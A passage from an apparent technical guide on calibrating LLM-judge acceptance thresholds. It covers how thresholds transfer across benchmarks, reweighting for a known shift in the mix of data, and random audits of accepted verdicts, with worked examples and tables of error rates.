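Larger changes in the data have pushed error rates above the tolerance. In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues calibrated judges on RewardBench with a tolerance of 10%, then applied the same thresholds to two harder benchmarks. The table gives the average error rate among accepted pairs, with the acceptance rate in brackets.

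| Judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% (59%) | 15.7% (60%) | 14.9% (63%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.9% (89%) | 18.3% (88%) | 18.7% (88%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.8% (98%) | 19.3% (98%) | 20.3% (98%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.8% (93%) | 18.9% (92%) | 17.1% (93%) |

All eight transfers missed the target, some with twice the permitted error. Acceptance rates barely changed, so a team monitoring only those would have missed the failure. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, was right on 89.4% of all RewardBench pairs. It almost met the target without abstaining, so calibration produced a very loose threshold. On MT-Bench it was right on only 78.4% of pairs, but the threshold still accepted nearly all its verdicts.

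In the opposite direction, thresholds from the harder benchmarks were too strict for RewardBench, where error rates were between 3.5% and 6.7% and the judges abstained more than they needed to. Badshah and colleagues also write that thresholds transfer well between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are similar in difficulty. That is mostly true, but three of the four judges calibrated on Chatbot Arena had error rates slightly above 10% on MT-Bench, up to 12.2%.

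Saeed and colleagues tested the same kind of calibration as the team's, also with δ = 0.1. Their models chose among options, such as the topic of a news article, rather than judging answers. They calibrated on six tasks and tested on nine changed datasets, including one of bank customers' requests with 77 possible categories. With three training runs per model, this gave 27 tests. The next table shows how many exceeded the 10% error limit.

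| Confidence score | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Score trained to predict errors | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

If the data had not changed, the guarantee would have allowed about three misses in 27 tests at this δ, apart from the noise of finite test sets. The tests share many items, so the counts are only a rough guide. Still, the difference between the scores shows that on changed data a poor confidence score can raise the error rate as well as the number of abstentions. For the smaller model, the average error was 16.0% with its own probability and 6.4% with the trained score, which also used the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones.

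No threshold would have helped much on the hardest datasets. On the bank requests and a set of financial news, even the 5% of answers the smaller model was most confident in were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

### Reweighting for a known change

If the team knows how the mix has changed, it can use its old labels to estimate the new agreement rate. It gives each calibration pair a weight that depends on its group:

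**weight = group's share of the new data / group's share of the calibration data**

Suppose that the 500 calibration pairs were 90% chat and 10% code, and that the new data is 70% chat and 30% code. Each chat pair then gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and each code pair a weight of 3. Say the 300 accepted pairs consisted of 270 chat pairs with 10 disagreements and 30 code pairs with 12. The estimated disagreement rate in the new data is

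**(10 × 0.78 + 12 × 3) / (270 × 0.78 + 30 × 3) ≈ 14.6%**

The old rate was 7.3%, so the threshold that passed before is now too loose. This estimate depends heavily on the 30 code pairs, since one more disagreement among them would raise it by a percentage point.

The binomial test can't take weighted counts, so the team can instead draw a smaller sample with the new mix from its old one. It keeps all 50 code pairs and keeps each of the 450 chat pairs with a probability of 26%. This leaves about 167 pairs, of which 30% are code, and the usual procedure applies to them with its full guarantee. However, this discards about two thirds of the labels. If the judge accepts 60% of the remaining pairs, a threshold can pass only if the judge disagrees with humans on at most five of those 100 pairs.

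The separate thresholds for chat and code described earlier are more robust. If agreement is at least 90% on each, it is at least 90% on any mix of the two, so the team doesn't need to know the new shares of chat and code.

All three methods assume that nothing has changed within a group. If the new coding questions are harder than the old ones, or if people now judge code differently, the weights can't correct for it. More detailed weights can account for harder questions, but not for a change in people's preferences. *Conformal Risk Control* extends its average guarantee to a changed mix of items if the distribution of labels for any given item stays the same.

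This condition often fails when the task changes. Shihab and Afrin compared labelled samples from before and after each move between tasks. In 71 of the 336 moves, they found a difference that a change in the mix of their three groups could not explain. They note that finding no difference doesn't prove that the condition holds, since the samples may be too small to reveal one.

The team also has to estimate the new shares from unlabelled data, and Aldirawi and colleagues note that errors in the weights require further allowances. Shihab and Afrin allow for these errors by computing a range for each group's share and keeping every answer that is plausible under any shares in those ranges. On the moves between tasks, this raised average coverage from 88.2% to 96.2%, but the proportion of items given a definite answer fell from 39% to about 13%.

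Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, found an even greater loss under a stricter guarantee, which limits the error rate among accepted items and also sets a minimum acceptance rate. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method could certify a threshold in 583 when the weights were known exactly, but in only eight when they were estimated. It never issued a false certificate, whereas a simpler method that treated the estimated weights as exact clearly violated its guarantee in 662 settings. When they tried to carry a threshold over from SQuAD, a set of reading questions, to NewsQA, which has questions about news articles, their method certified none.

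Unlabelled data add almost nothing without an assumption about the labels. Shihab and Afrin prove that a method with 90% coverage under every possible change in people's labels must return both answers on at least 80% of items. Saeed and colleagues likewise state that no guarantee is possible for changes that the calibration data don't cover.

### An audit of recent verdicts

The most direct check is to label a random sample of recently accepted items and compute the same upper bound as in calibration. This requires no assumption about how the population has changed, because the sample comes from the new population.

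Suppose the team released a new version of its chatbot last month and kept the judge's threshold at 0.85. It draws 200 pairs at random from those the judge accepted since the release. People label them under the original instructions, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and disagree with the judge on 12. The observed disagreement rate is 6%. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound is

**U(200, 12) ≈ 8.8%**

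The bound is below 10%, so the team again has 90% confidence, in the sense explained earlier, that the judge meets its target on data like last month's. The calculation is simpler than the original calibration because the team tests only one threshold, which it fixed before drawing the sample.

With 200 pairs, the possible results fall into three ranges:

| Disagreements | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | The threshold passes at δ = 0.1 |
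| 15 to 27 | The audit is inconclusive |
| 28 or more | There is good evidence that the judge misses the target |

The limit of 28 was worked out earlier for a batch of 200 pairs. The middle range is wide, so a good judge can easily fail to pass. A judge with a true agreement rate of 95% passes about 92% of the time, but one with a rate of 93% passes only about 57% of the time. A team that expects a close result should label more pairs and decide how many before seeing any labels.

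The team can also prepare for a failure by testing its stricter thresholds first. It starts with the audited pairs that score 0.95 or higher, then moves to 0.90 and finally to 0.85, stopping at the first failure as it did in calibration. If 0.90 passes and 0.85 doesn't, the team can raise the threshold to 0.90 and keep using the judge without collecting more labels. If the strictest threshold fails, the team needs a new calibration set or a better judge.

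The sample has to be random, because choosing pairs that users complained about would make the judge look worse than it is, and choosing pairs that are easy to label would make it look better. The sample should also include ties and other difficult cases that the team may have removed from the calibration set. Since the audit covers only accepted pairs, every label counts toward the bound, whereas the team would have to label about 333 pairs to get 200 accepted ones in a new calibration set.

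An audit of last month's verdicts doesn't cover next month's, so the team has to decide when to repeat it. A new chatbot, judge or group of users is an obvious reason to do so. Between audits, the team can watch for changes it can detect without labels, such as a rise in the share of coding questions. Saeed and colleagues tested a simple version that compares how often a model picks each option in its last 50 answers with how often it did so before. It detected 95% to 99% of the changes in how common each correct answer was, with false alarms in at most 5% of unchanged streams. Such monitoring can't detect a change in what people prefer, because that shows up only in new labels.
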